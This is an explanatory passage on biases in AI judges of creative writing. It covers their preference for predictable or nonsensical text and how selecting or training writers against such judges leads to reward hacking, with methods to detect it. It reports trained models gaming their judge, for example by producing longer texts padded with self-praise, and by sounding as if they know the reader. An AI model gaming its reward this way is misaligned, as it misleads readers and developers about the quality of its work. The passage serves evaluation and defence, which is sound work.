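Judges may also favour writing that sounds familiar to them. The Llama judge that Tutone and colleagues tested preferred AI-written stories, which is one reason to suspect this. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested whether training causes this preference. They followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the pre-trained version through instruction and preference training. At each stage, the model wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family.

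To measure predictability, they had a language model read each story and recorded the probability, P, that it gave to each word or part of a word before seeing it. A story's surprise score is the average of −ln P, so a lower score means a more predictable story. They then fitted this formula to each judge's probability of choosing story X over story Y:

p = a + b × (difference in surprise) + c × (difference in log length)

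A negative b means that the judge prefers the more predictable of two equally long stories.

Training made the stories more predictable. As measured by a model from the other family, OLMo-2's trained stories were 7% to 9% less surprising than those of its pre-trained version, and Zephyr's were 24% to 25% less surprising. When the judges were asked which story was better, training did not increase any judge's preference for the more predictable story by as much as one percentage point on the best estimate, though the 95% upper bound was about five points for the pairs that differed most. But when they were asked which story was more creative, training strengthened their preferences for longer stories and for stories in one position.

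These results cover two small families and ten prompts. The stories in each pair also came from different stages of training, so predictability was hard to separate from everything else that training changed. The study compared AI-written stories only with each other, so it doesn't contradict the Llama result.

Nik Khah and Bahreini first checked whether each judge could distinguish a story from the same words in random order. Every judge chose the intact story at least 88% of the time when asked which text was better, but the trained judges chose it only 13% to 48% of the time when asked which was more creative. Larger models can make similar mistakes. In an experiment described in The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), Munich researcher Christoph Heilig found that OpenAI's GPT models consistently rated pseudo-literary nonsense above simpler text.

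The developer can easily detect this fault by adding a few scrambled stories to the test. To check whether the judge favours predictable writing, the developer can fit the formula above separately to the judge's choices and the readers' choices. If b is clearly negative for the judge but near zero for the readers, the judge favours predictable writing and the readers don't.

### Selecting or training text against the judge

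A bias that does little harm in a test can do much more once a developer uses the judge to choose or improve texts. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the text's true value plus bias plus noise. Choosing the text with the highest score therefore favours texts that the judge overrates as well as good ones.

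Suppose the drafts' true appeal to a reader has a standard deviation of one point, and the judge's errors are independent with the same standard deviation. If the judge picks the best of 16 drafts, the winner's score will be about 2.5 points above average, but its true appeal will be only about 1.25 points above average, because half of the apparent gain is error. Selection is still worthwhile here, since the chosen draft is better on average than a random one.

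Choosing from more drafts can also make the result worse. Suppose one draft in 50 mentions the reader's hobbies for no good reason, and the judge always scores such drafts highest although the reader dislikes them. The chance that at least one draft does this is 8% among four drafts and 98% among 200, so the judge will almost certainly pick a draft the reader dislikes from the larger set.

Training a writer against the judge has a similar effect, because the writer learns to produce whatever scores well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a pattern that researchers measured in 2023. As training moves the writer further from its starting point, the true reward rises and then falls, while the judge's score keeps rising. The turning point depends partly on how many human comparisons the judge learned from. A personalised judge has few comparisons from any one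 reader, so its turning point may come early.

For example, in *Writing-Zero* (2025), a creative-writing model trained against a reward model that outputs only a score produced texts about 45% longer than those of a model trained with a different kind of judge. The explanations and self-praise it added were about seven times as long. A model trained against a personalised judge could learn to sound as if it knew the reader, as in the experiment by Spohn and colleagues. PARL's training against imitations gives some protection, but only against the kinds of imitation it included.

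The judge's earlier tests used ordinary texts, so they can't rule out that it misranks the best ones. The best texts are a small part of an ordinary test set, and errors on them barely affect overall accuracy. In simulations, *Chasing the Tail* (2025) found that a judge that misranks only the best texts can look acceptable under light optimisation, but its results collapse as optimisation increases.

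A second judge not used in training can give an early warning if its scores stop rising while the first judge's keep rising. But the judges may share a bias, such as a preference for length, so the developer needs fresh ratings from readers. These should cover the texts that the first judge selected or helped to produce, and a developer who is training a writer should collect them at several points during training.

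When a judge is used to select drafts, the reader can compare four drafts from the same set without knowing how each was chosen: the judge's pick using this reader's profile, its pick using another reader's profile, a consensus judge's pick, and a random draft. If the reader likes the first more than the random draft but no more than the other two, the judge is selecting for general quality rather than this reader's preferences.
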